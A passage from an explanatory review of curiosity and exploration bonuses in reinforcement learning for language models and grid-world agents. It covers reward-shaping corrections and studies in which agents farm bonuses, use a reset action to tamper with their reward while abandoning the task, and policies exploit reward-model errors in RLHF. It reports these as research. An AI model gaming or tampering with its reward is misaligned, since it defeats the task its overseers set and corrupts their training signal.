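The bonus improved average accuracy only when its weight was reduced during training. With a constant weight, accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. Reducing the weight steadily gave 48.7%, and reducing it along a cosine curve gave 49.7%. The best result, 50.6%, came from keeping the weight high early on and then dropping it abruptly. Dai and colleagues compared these schedules on the same benchmarks they used for the main result, so part of the 2.4-point gain may come from picking the best of four.

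The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. With plain GRPO, this difference was present early in training but gradually vanished. A system whose confidence helps separate likely mistakes from likely successes is easier to use, even if its accuracy is only slightly better.

### Paying for disagreement about an answer's prospects

Dai and colleagues also designed a bonus for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training method in which a second network, the critic, estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to end up correct. They gave the critic several outputs, called heads, and the bonus grows with the standard deviation of the heads' estimates. The system caps the bonus at a third of the advantage's size and adds it to the advantage at each token.

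| Number of heads | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 pass@16 | AIME 2025 pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain PPO) | 46.5% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 35.5% | 45.5% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 46.4% | 37.1% |
| 16 | 48.6% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

Using four or more heads raised accuracy by about two points. The pass@16 results vary too much to show which number of heads is best. With four heads, the score rose almost 12 points on one year's AIME problems and fell half a point on the other's.

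The heads' disagreement behaved somewhat like a count. It fell as training went on and was greater on two sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on. Dai and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the disagreement approaches a standard count-based bonus. But their formula gives zero disagreement if every head trains on all the data, as in their versions with two and four heads, so the proof doesn't explain why those heads disagreed. Different starting weights are a likely cause.

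This bonus is also less widely usable than the perplexity bonus because it needs a critic. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic are now the most widely used.

### Paying for different meanings

Two answers can use different words for the same argument. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, therefore compare answers by the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They average an answer's hidden states over all its tokens and compress the result to 512 numbers, h. The bonus for each answer in a group is

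bonus = hᵀ S⁻¹ h, where S = λI + sum of hhᵀ over the group

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. S records which directions the group's answers point in, and multiplying by its inverse makes common directions count for less. Researchers call this an elliptical bonus because answers with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse.

Suppose h has two numbers instead of 512, seven answers have h = (1, 0), one has h = (0, 1), and λ = 0.01. S then has 7.01 and 1.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each of the seven similar answers gets a bonus of 1/7.01, or about 0.14, and the other answer gets 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The bonus is roughly 1 divided by the number of answers whose h points in the same direction, so it works like a count without sorting answers into buckets.

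Real answers never match exactly, and a vector of 512 numbers has room for every answer in a group to point in its own direction. If λ were close to zero, even near-paraphrases could all get a bonus near 1. The choice of λ therefore determines how different two answers must be to count as different when the bonus is calculated.

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training, a check that takes little compute and that other designers could copy. They generated a large pool of answers to each question, used the bonus to pick a small, varied subset, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this was more than 50% more efficient than random picking on two maths benchmarks, a programming benchmark and a number puzzle. The gains were largest on hard questions. For the weakest models, the bonus had no effect or made results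 worse, presumably because their hidden states capture meaning less well. It also failed when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. They suspect that incoherent answers looked new in the hidden states but were no more likely to be right.

The method looks most useful where checking is expensive. In a preliminary test on computer-generated protein sequences, finding a plausible one took an average of 240.3 checks with random picking and 6.7 with the bonus. The test used a prediction program to assess plausibility, so the benefit has not been confirmed in a laboratory.

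Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, adding the bonus to the task reward. Plain GRPO beat the original model when each model had few attempts per problem, but fell below it when they had many. The model trained with the bonus matched or beat the original given many attempts, with a small loss in performance given few. On AIME 2024, it did as well with 80 attempts as the GRPO model did with 256. On MATH and GSM8K, the GRPO model also needed at least three times as many attempts to match it, and on one of them more than thirteen times as many. The bonus would help someone who generates many programs and tests them all, but might give slightly worse results to someone who asks once and uses the answer.

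The bonus is calculated by comparing an answer only with others in the same group, so it never fades. If an approach appears once in every group of eight throughout training, it gets a high bonus every time, whether or not it ever works.

Tuyls and colleagues also found that training with the bonus led to answers that were less probable under the original model, whereas plain GRPO led to answers that were more probable under it. They take this, together with the pass@k results, as a sign that training can go beyond sharpening what a model already does. The likelihood comparison adds little support for that conclusion, because it included wrong answers as well as right ones, and odd mistakes are also improbable under the original model.

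### Favouring right answers that were improbable

Tuyls and colleagues compared their bonus with the "unlikeliness" reward of He and colleagues (2025), which they describe as multiplying the task reward by a larger number when the model was less likely to write the answer. A wrong answer with a task reward of 0 therefore still gets 0, however unlikely it was.

In a group with six familiar right answers, one improbable right answer and one wrong answer, plain GRPO gives all seven right answers an advantage of 0.38. If the multiplier is 1.2 for the improbable answer and 1 for the rest, the improbable answer's advantage rises to 0.87 and that of each familiar right answer falls to 0.29. The improbable answer then counts about three times as much as each familiar one, which counteracts the tendency of training to squeeze out rare methods.

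Because the unlikeliness reward works by multiplying the reward for right answers, the model still learns nothing from a group with no right answer. The method can keep the model from losing a rare solution it has already found, but it can't help the model find one.

On AIME 2024, the unlikeliness reward did slightly better than the elliptical bonus up to 64 attempts and worse beyond that. On MATH and GSM8K, the elliptical bonus roughly matched or beat the unlikeliness reward with two or more attempts. On all three benchmarks, the elliptical bonus needed a quarter to half as many attempts to match the unlikeliness reward's result at 256 attempts.

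### Protecting words that start a new line of thought

Some improbable words, such as "wait" or "however", matter because a model that writes them in the middle of a solution often goes on to reconsider it. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO gradually stops a model from using such words where they are improbable. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if the final answer is wrong, training makes "wait" less likely even where reconsidering was sensible, and a word that already had a probability of only 2% can soon disappear from the model's outputs.

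A general bonus for randomness didn't fix this. It also made irrelevant words such as "cost" more common in the middle of calculations, and performance collapsed sooner than with plain GRPO.

Huang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a bonus. At each point in an answer, their method discards every possible next token that has less than 2% of the probability of the likeliest one. If the likeliest token has a probability of 80%, the cutoff is 1.6%, so "wait" at 3% stays and "cost" at 0.1% goes. The method rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and penalises the model for letting any of these tokens drift toward zero. The penalty applies only when the token the model wrote meets three conditions:

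- its probability was among the lowest 0.5% or 1% in the current batch
- it survived the cutoff
- its rollout had a negative advantage.

With this penalty, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.17% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, which Huang and colleagues report as an improvement of 2.66% over earlier methods. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps without a collapse, using 81,204 hours of processor time.

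The cutoff relies on useful words being more probable than useless ones. Huang and colleagues found that this holds on average, but a useful word can still fall below the cutoff. One of the method's two versions recalculates the cutoff from the current model, so a word that has already become too improbable is no longer protected.

### A search agent that did no better with a bonus

These results come mainly from questions that a model answers by itself. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that can search for documents. It measured PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. Varying k and T separately shows whether more attempts or more searching helps.

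Their hardest questions needed two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first find out who directed the film and then look up that person. Given 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 77 of 100 such questions before training. GRPO with only the task reward raised this to 81, gaining five questions and losing one. Accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%. This is the reverse of the pattern Deng and colleagues found in mathematics.

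Zhai and colleagues also trained a version with a novelty bonus. A rollout earned an extra 0.1 if no other rollout in the batch had retrieved the same set of documents. This version solved 78 questions, adding four and losing three.

That is weak evidence against the bonus. A memory conflict on a shared computer stopped the run at step 700 of 1,000, and Zhai and colleagues call the comparison indicative rather than definitive. The run without a bonus had also solved only 78 questions at step 850, before reaching 81 by step 1,000. Each result comes from a single run, and even the better one, with five questions added and one lost, would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way.

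A better reason to doubt this particular bonus is that it can reward less efficient searching. Each question came with ten documents, two of which contained the answer. If two rollouts retrieve only those two documents, their sets match and neither gets the bonus, but a rollout that also retrieves an irrelevant document might get it. GRPO's scaling makes this worse, as it does with the perplexity bonus. When all eight rollouts on a question are wrong, a bonus of only 0.1 can count as much as a right answer.

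There was also little need to make the model's searches more varied. In 64 attempts, it produced about 40 different sequences of queries before training and about 45 after training with the plain task reward. Zhai and colleagues also used the original model to score successful answers from the trained one, and perplexity was higher for the reasoning (3.08) than for the queries (2.07). If training mostly changed how the model used what it had found, a bonus for finding different documents was applied to the wrong step.

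### Which kind of rarity matters to a user

These methods measure different kinds of rarity, and some of them pay for wrong answers.

| Method | What it treats as rare | Can a wrong answer benefit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity bonus (Dai and colleagues) | Wording that the model finds improbable | Yes, if its task reward is −1 |
| Disagreement bonus (Dai and colleagues) | An unfinished answer with uncertain prospects | Yes |
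| Elliptical bonus (Tuyls and colleagues) | A meaning unlike the others in the group | Yes |
| Unlikeliness reward (He and colleagues) | A right answer that the model seldom writes | No, if its task reward is 0 |
| Low-probability penalty (Huang and colleagues) | A plausible but improbable next word | Yes, it protects words only in rollouts with a negative advantage |
| Document bonus (Zhai and colleagues) | A set of documents that no other rollout retrieved | Yes |

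Few users care about rare words for their own sake. Writing "Wait" is useful only if the model then finds its mistake, and surprising wording may just be a clumsy paraphrase. Rare meanings matter more to someone who can check many candidates, such as a programmer with a good set of tests, and rare solutions are useful when the standard method sometimes fails.

Most users want the model to solve rare problems, but none of these methods rewards that directly. A simple bonus can't do so in GRPO. Suppose the hospital trains a language model to assign medical codes to its notes and adds 0.5 to the reward of every rollout on a note about the metabolic disease. The group's average reward also rises by 0.5, so every advantage stays the same and the bonus has no effect.

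The hospital could instead multiply the advantages on those notes after GRPO has calculated them, which works like class weights for a fixed dataset. That helps only if at least one rollout in the group finds the right code. The hospital could make this more likely by generating more rollouts for the rare notes. If the model finds the right code in 1% of rollouts, a group of 64 contains at least one success 47% of the time, compared with 8% for a group of eight. The larger group takes eight times as much computing on each rare note, but this adds little to the total because only 20 of the 10,000 notes are rare.

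## Limiting the bonus, and how agents collect it without doing the task

A curiosity bonus can be tiny at each step and still add up to more than the task reward. Suppose an agent in a maze earns 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the attempt, and a bonus of 0.02 at every step until then. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99. An agent that wanders forever earns 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2.0. An agent that reaches the exit after 50 steps earns only 1.40, of which 0.79 comes from bonuses and 0.61 from the discounted exit reward.

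With these numbers, the exit is worth reaching only if the bonus is less than 0.01 per step, which is the task reward times (1 − 0.99). If rewards keep 99.9% of their value from one step to the next, the limit drops to 0.001. Capping each bonus, as Dai and colleagues do with their perplexity bonus, works for a language model that gets one bonus per answer, but it is much less effective for an agent that gets a bonus at each of several thousand steps.

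A bonus that shrinks with familiarity is safer. If the agent earns 0.02/√N on its Nth visit to a place, a hundred visits earn about 0.37 before discounting, and only the first three earn more than 0.01 each. But this assumes the count carries over from one attempt to the next. Some designers restart it because each attempt may take place in a new maze that the agent has to explore afresh. The same hundred visits then earn 0.37 in every attempt, whereas they would earn less than 0.01 by the thousandth attempt if the count carried over.

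### Reducing the weight during training

The simplest remedy is to gradually reduce the bonus's weight to zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES). The weight starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each attempt. If C is 1,000, the weight is 0.5 after 500 attempts and 0 after 1,000. From then on the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the bonus no longer affects which policy is best.

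A bonus that fades during training still affects what the agent learns before it disappears. With the constant bonus of 0.02, wandering earns more reward than finishing until the weight falls to 0.5. By then the agent has spent 500 attempts learning to wander, which it has to unlearn in the remaining time. If the designer shrinks the weight sooner, the bonus may disappear before the agent has ever found the exit. The right schedule depends on how long exploration will take, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

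A method called EIPO adjusts the bonus's weight automatically, raising it when the agent needs to explore and lowering it otherwise. Forbes and colleagues object that the method needs extra networks and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Another approach keeps the bonus but prevents agents from earning extra reward by repeating a loop. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two early failures of this kind. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A bicycle-riding agent rewarded for moving toward a goal rode in small circles, because it earned reward while heading toward the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

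Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and pays the agent for changes in it:

shaping reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount, such as 0.99. Suppose an open door has a potential of 1 and a closed door 0. Opening the door pays 0.99. Closing it on the next step pays −1, which counts as −0.99 because it comes a step later. The agent therefore gains nothing by opening and closing the door all day.

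The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. After three steps, the discounted total is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel in a telescoping sum, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't change Φ₀, which depends only on where it starts. If the attempt goes on forever, discounting shrinks the other remaining term to zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains best.

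If the attempt ends after N steps, the total still includes γᴺΦ(final state). The agent can influence where it ends up, so it might stop in a state with a high potential without finishing the task. The usual fix is to set the potential to zero at the end, so that the last step removes the potential the agent has built up.

### Giving curiosity bonuses the same property

A curiosity bonus doesn't fit Ng, Harada and Russell's formula, because it depends on the agent's history as well as its present state. The same room gives a larger bonus on the first visit than on the tenth. Forbes and colleagues get around this by giving the bonus as usual and subtracting all of it on the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. If γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 at the start of an attempt that ends 50 steps later, the deduction is 0.1/0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.165. Discounted back to the start,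 the deduction is exactly 0.1, so the agent's total discounted bonus is zero whatever it does.

The proof requires each bonus to depend only on what the agent has done so far. Counts, prediction error and random network distillation meet this condition, but empowerment usually doesn't. The in-context bonus of Elmoznino and colleagues wouldn't either, because it scores an observation by how much the observation improves later predictions.

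A bonus that always adds up to zero can still help, because the agent takes time to learn about the deduction. The bonus arrives immediately and the deduction much later, so for a while the agent explores as though the bonus were worth having. Forbes and colleagues intend this. But the method then depends on the agent learning the task before it learns that exploring brings no net bonus, and they acknowledge that in easy environments the agent can learn these in the opposite order.

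The deduction can also mislead the agent. If every attempt ends with a large deduction, the agent may learn to avoid ending the attempt, even by reaching the goal. One remedy is to subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that bonuses and deductions both average about zero. Another, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), deducts each bonus after a fixed delay, such as one step or ten, instead of deducting them all at the end.

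Forbes and colleagues tested these versions in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for the nth visit to a square was 0.025/n, the count restarted with each attempt, and γ was 0.995. Waiting a step before reaching the goal reduces what the agent earns from the goal by at most 0.005. The agent gets bonuses of 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063 for a second, third and fourth step on the same square, so it earns more by lingering.

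| Bonus | Training steps needed | Average length of an attempt afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Never learned | 635 steps |
| Ordinary count bonus | 6.07 million | 62 steps |
| Deducted at the end | Never learned | 635 steps |
| Deducted at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51 steps |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 38 steps |
| Deducted after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38 steps |
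| Deducted after 1 step | 5.86 million | 36 steps |
| Deducted after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 38 steps |

With the ordinary bonus, the agent reached the goal, but by a slow route. Most of the six corrected bonuses worked much better, but with one of them the agent never learned to reach the goal. All six have the same guarantee about the best policy, so a designer can't use it to choose between them.

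The results seem to come from one training run per version, so the small differences mean little. The corrections also helped less in an easier setting with γ at 0.99 and a weight of 0.005. Agents had no incentive to linger there, so the ordinary bonus needed no correcting. The ordinary bonus cut the training needed from 2.95 million steps to 1.46 million, and four of the six corrected versions needed more steps than that.

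### Where the agents actually went

Most tests of curiosity bonuses report only the task reward. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) also reports where agents spent their time. The researchers used PPO to train agents ten times on each of five maps from MiniGrid, the collection of grid worlds that includes DoorKey. The agents received a count bonus, an entropy bonus for unpredictable actions, a prediction-error bonus or no bonus. The researchers also trained agents with a GRM-corrected version of each bonus.

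To compare two policies, they took the share of time each one spent on every square and added up the differences. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 2 if the agents never use the same square. A score of 0.4 means that the agent spends 20% of its time in different places from the agent without a bonus. These are the average scores on four maps, without and then with the correction:

| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
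| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.63 |

The bonuses changed behaviour noticeably, and the correction brought it closer to that of the agent without a bonus in only five of twelve cases. Some of the difference is probably ordinary variation between training runs, but it's unclear how much, because Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report how far two agents without a bonus differ from each other.

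A bonus can also change an agent's behaviour for the better. In the empty room, the agent with the corrected entropy bonus had one of the highest scores because it had learned the ideal route, along the top edge and down the side. The agent without a bonus often took a slightly worse route. The researchers judged from maps of the agents' movements that the bonuses mostly brought agents closer to the ideal behaviour.

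The bonuses did the clearest harm in the four-room map, where the goal appears in a random place. Five of the six bonuses lowered the average task reward, and visit maps show agents spending too long exploring inside rooms. The correction partly fixed this for the entropy and prediction-error bonuses. But with the corrected count bonus, the agent hardly visited the area around the goal in the layout that the researchers mapped.

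On a larger version of DoorKey, agents without a bonus never learned the task. Agents with the count bonus succeeded in four runs out of ten, and agents with the corrected count bonus in six. On the map with red and blue doors, agents succeeded in eight runs without a bonus, all ten with the count bonus, and seven with the corrected count bonus. The correction may not have caused the drop from ten to seven, because the researchers tuned the weights separately and settled on 1 for the ordinary count bonus and 0.1 for the corrected one.

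Training was also short. The paper gives three different figures for its length, but its other settings imply about 2 million steps. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that a guarantee about the best policy may not matter much if training stops before the agent reaches that policy.

### When the corrections remove too much

Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test because agents rarely score any points there without an exploration bonus. Random network distillation helps agents explore the game, but they also tend to stay close to the deadly skulls, because close encounters remain rare enough to earn a bonus. Researchers call this habit "dancing with skulls".

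Forbes and colleagues tried PIES, GRM and deduction at the end of the attempt in this game, and none of them did better than the uncorrected bonus. Even if a correction leaves the best policy unchanged, it can remove the help the agent needs to get close to that policy.

Their alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when that bonus would alter the choice of action. Suppose the best action is worth 1.0 in task reward and leads to 0.1 in bonuses, while a worse action is worth 0.9 and leads to 0.3. With bonuses included, the worse action totals 1.2 and the best action 1.1, so ADOPS reduces the worse action's bonus to just under 0.2. If the worse action led to only 0.15 in bonuses, ADOPS would not change it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people sometimes take the 1999 theorem to mean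 that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based, and lists ADOPS among the methods that go beyond that form.

Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS beat the uncorrected bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. However, the ideal version requires knowing how much task reward each action leads to under the best policy, and an agent with this information wouldn't need a bonus. In practice, ADOPS relies on estimates from the agent's critic networks, which are likely to be poor early in training, when the agent has seldom earned task reward.

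### A bounded reward and a reset action

All these corrections are meant to keep the agent from gaining by neglecting the task to pursue the bonus. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether that is enough when the agent can also tamper with the reward. The study and its sequel are single-author preprints that test one learning algorithm, PPO, in small grid worlds. Metoyer registered predictions before running the experiments, and nine of the first study's 23 hypotheses turned out to be wrong.

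The reward in the first study is modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step up to a maximum of 1, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and it earns

satisfaction reward = D before the step − D after the step

on top of the task reward. It is not a pure novelty bonus, since two of the needs reward steps toward solving the task. When Metoyer tested the need for new views alone, it helped agents less than an ordinary count bonus did.

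This reward telescopes too. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't fall below zero, so the agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs in one attempt. Solving DoorKey quickly earns almost 1 in task reward.

Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. Pressing this reset at the start earns the full 0.75, but the limit still holds, so an agent that presses it and never solves the task earns at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a way to solve DoorKey that earned at least 1.46 after discounting, so the agent had no reward-based reason to abandon the task. It did have a reason to use the reset, because in the best of these solutions the agent pressed it once or twice before going to the goal.

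The agents abandoned it anyway. These are the numbers of training runs, out of 20, that learned to solve the task reliably:

| Task and settings | Without the reset | With the reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, normalized | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, not normalized | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey, fast-growing needs, normalized | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, fast-growing needs, not normalized | 20 | 0 |
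| KeyCorridor, slow-growing needs, normalized | 20 | 0 |

"Normalized" means PPO rescales the advantages in each small batch to a standard size, much as GRPO does within a group. In DoorKey, the total fell from 71 of 80 runs to 2. KeyCorridor is a similar task in which the agent unlocks a door and picks up a ball.

With slow-growing needs and normalization, the reset made the satisfaction reward harmful instead of helpful. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. With the satisfaction reward added, they solved it in all 20, but in only 1 when the reset was available.

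### Why the best policy wasn't the one they learned

The agents chose almost at random among their seven actions, one of which was pressing the reset button. An agent choosing purely at random would press it on 14% of steps. Late in training, agents with slow-growing needs pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps, and those with fast-growing needs on 19% to 27%. The agents often picked up the key but seldom opened the door, and they used nearly all of the 640 steps.

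The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs with the reset, but it didn't learn to return to it. In half of the runs, it first got there within about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps.

Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that random behaviour already earns nearly all the reward available from the needs. An agent that presses the reset every seven steps or so keeps its needs low without learning anything. The trained agents collected 93% to 96% of the 0.75 limit. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then have masked the rare reward for reaching the goal.

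Based on the formula, another contributing cause may be that each press of the reset nearly wiped out the satisfaction reward that was guiding the agent from the key to the door. With slow growth, a need rises by 1/160 per step. An agent that picks up the key after ten steps normally earns about 0.32 for it, because the need has grown to 0.56. If the agent pressed the reset at the start, the need has grown only to 0.06 by then, and picking up the key earns 0.004.

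In either case, the best policy was sound, but the agent didn't learn it. Proofs about shaping rewards compare complete policies, and they can show that an agent that solves the task will earn more than one that doesn't. But PPO makes small changes to its current policy, based on that policy's recent experience. If an agent already earns a fair amount of reward and rarely reaches the goal, these changes may barely move it toward the best policy, however much more that policy would earn.

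This does not directly test the corrections that Forbes and colleagues proposed, because the satisfaction reward only resembles potential-based shaping with −D as the potential. It leaves out the discount and the deduction at the end, so it doesn't preserve the best policy exactly, as the one or two useful presses show. Nobody in these studies gave an agent with a GRM-corrected bonus a way to reset its counts.

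### Charging for the reset

Metoyer next charged the agent for each press, using DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalization. Each row covers 20 runs:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Average success rate over training | Steps spent pressing, late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4% | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 15% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 82% | 0.0% |
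| No reset action | 20 | 90% | |

A penalty of 0.1 for each press of the reset was enough to get the agent solving the task again in every run. A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a full attempt, so it would lose 9.1, twelve times as much as it could earn from its needs. Metoyer had expected the penalty to fail, with the agent solving the task in only three runs.

The result is encouraging but limited, because learning was still slower than without the reset and Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1. Penalizing tampering also requires the designer to know which action tampers with the reward and to detect every use of it. A designer who can do both might do better to remove the action. A penalty makes more sense when the action also has a legitimate use, as with a command that can delete either temporary files or the file that stores the counts.

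### Farming that doesn't pay

Farming needs no reset, since the agent can drop a key and pick it up again. In one experiment, Metoyer gave agents a fixed bonus for every pickup and every use of a door. The agents farmed it in all 20 runs, with about 297 pickups per attempt and a total bonus of 77. The task itself could earn at most 1 per attempt, so farming was the sensible choice.

Agents with the satisfaction reward sometimes farmed too, and they did it more often when their needs grew faster. In DoorKey with normalization, agents farmed in none of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step, 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. They would have earned more by solving the task. In runs with even faster growth, farmers ended each attempt with an average satisfaction reward between −1.5 and −1.3, because they kept relieving the need to pick things up while the other two needs stayed near their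 maximum.

Agents may have farmed because they got into the habit before they ever found the goal. Metoyer tested this by starting some agents in the same room as the goal early in training. This did not reduce farming, which occurred in 10 of 20 runs with the head start and 9 of 20 without it.

Turning off normalization stopped agents from farming the satisfaction reward, but without normalization, agents trained on the task reward alone never learned DoorKey. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pickups early in training and then almost always stopped. So whether agents farm a reward for repeatable events also depends on the task and on details of the learning algorithm unrelated to the reward.

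### A reward found by search

People designed all the rewards described so far. A program could instead try many rewards and keep the one that trains the best agents, which might also weed out rewards that are easy to exploit. Metoyer (2026) tested this idea in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*.

The search covered satisfaction rewards with four needs: to see new views, pick things up, drop them, and open or close doors (or open boxes). Each need had three parameters: its weight, how much the relevant event relieved it, and how fast it grew back. The program trained agents with each candidate reward on two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, and scored the reward by the agents' average success rate over training. It chose candidates with CMA-ES, an algorithm that samples later candidates mostly near those that have scored well.

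The search found a reward that is hard to farm. It gives a bonus for the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door in each attempt, but not for repeating them, because those three needs never recover. Only the need for new views does, and it takes about 258 steps to recover completely.

Metoyer then tried it on a harder version of KeyCorridor, which the search had never used. These are the results of 20 runs for each reward:

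| Reward | Average success rate over training | Runs that solved the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 0.4% | 0 |
| Count bonus for new views | 6.4% | 0 |
| Best reward from a random search | 29.8% | 0 |
| Reward found by CMA-ES | 45.7% | 4 |
| Hand-designed satisfaction reward | 76.8% | 20 |

The searched reward clearly carried over to the new task, though this is only one task. The hand-designed reward did better there, probably because Metoyer had built it around the events that mattered in that task. It rewarded the agent for picking up the key rather than any object, and for opening the locked door rather than any door. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward used general events, it did much worse than the searched reward.

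Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with the searched reward and a free reset. Their average success rate over training fell from 82.9% to 13.6%, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents with no satisfaction reward had averaged 28.6% in a separate set of runs.

The agents gained almost no extra satisfaction reward in exchange, averaging 0.637 per attempt with the reset and 0.592 without it. The design that made the reward hard to collect repeatedly may also have made the reset more damaging. Because three of the needs never grow back, a single press at the start removes all satisfaction reward for pickups, drops and doors for the rest of the attempt. An agent choosing at random among seven actions has about a two in three chance of pressing the reset within its first seven steps.

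The search could not have selected against this weakness, because no agent had a reset action during the search. Metoyer recommends that the search environments include any exploits a designer can anticipate. A reward that agents can easily exploit would then score low and probably lose to one that is harder to exploit, but this does not protect against exploits nobody anticipated.

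## When exploration finds faults in the task reward

A curiosity bonus can do harm even if the policy never farms it or tampers with it. The bonus sends the policy to unusual cases, and the task reward may be wrong for some of them. If it is, training reinforces whatever the policy did there.

This risk is greatest when the task reward comes from another network. A simple rule can check a diagnosis code, but not whether a discharge summary is clear and accurate. If the hospital wants a language model to write these summaries, it can show doctors pairs of summaries, record which one they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It then trains the language model, called the policy, on the reward model's scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most versions also penalise the policy for moving far from a reference model,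 usually the policy before RLHF.

### Why reward models err on unusual answers

Suppose the doctors compare 5,000 pairs of summaries, and only ten of the pairs concern the metabolic disease. The reward model has enough data to learn what doctors want in a summary about high blood pressure, but it has to extrapolate for the metabolic disease. It may therefore rely on features that usually accompany good summaries, such as tidy headings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) attributes reward hacking to reward models that are roughly right about typical answers but give high scores to some atypical ones because of accidental correlations.

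The reward model's errors go in both directions, but a policy that looks for high scores mostly finds the overestimates. Suppose familiar summaries have a true value of 0.70 and unusual ones 0.50, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on familiar summaries and 0.30 on unusual ones. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, about 2% of familiar summaries score above 0.80, compared with 16% of unusual ones, even though the unusual ones are worse.

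Adding a bonus equal to the standard deviation widens the gap. The total then exceeds 0.80 for 16% of familiar summaries and 50% of unusual ones.

More searching can expose these faults even without a bonus. Yu and colleagues had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers and fell to 71.5% at 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

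### Adding or subtracting uncertainty

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and answer B a score of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.30. B ranks higher if we add the uncertainty to the score (1.00 to 0.85), but A ranks higher if we subtract it (0.75 to 0.40).

The better choice depends on what happens afterward. Suppose A is really worth 0.80, B is equally likely to be worth 1.00 or 0.40, and the same choice comes up 100 times.

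The first trial of B yields 0.10 less than A on average. If a doctor checks B that first time and the hospital corrects the reward model, the policy then uses B if it is worth 1.00 and A otherwise, for an average of 0.90 per choice. The expected total is 0.70 + 99 × 0.90 = 89.8, compared with 80 for always choosing A.

If nobody checks, B keeps its score of 0.70 and its bonus of 0.30, so the policy chooses it every time, for an expected total of 70. Subtracting the uncertainty would have been safer, but it would never have revealed that B might be worth 1.00.

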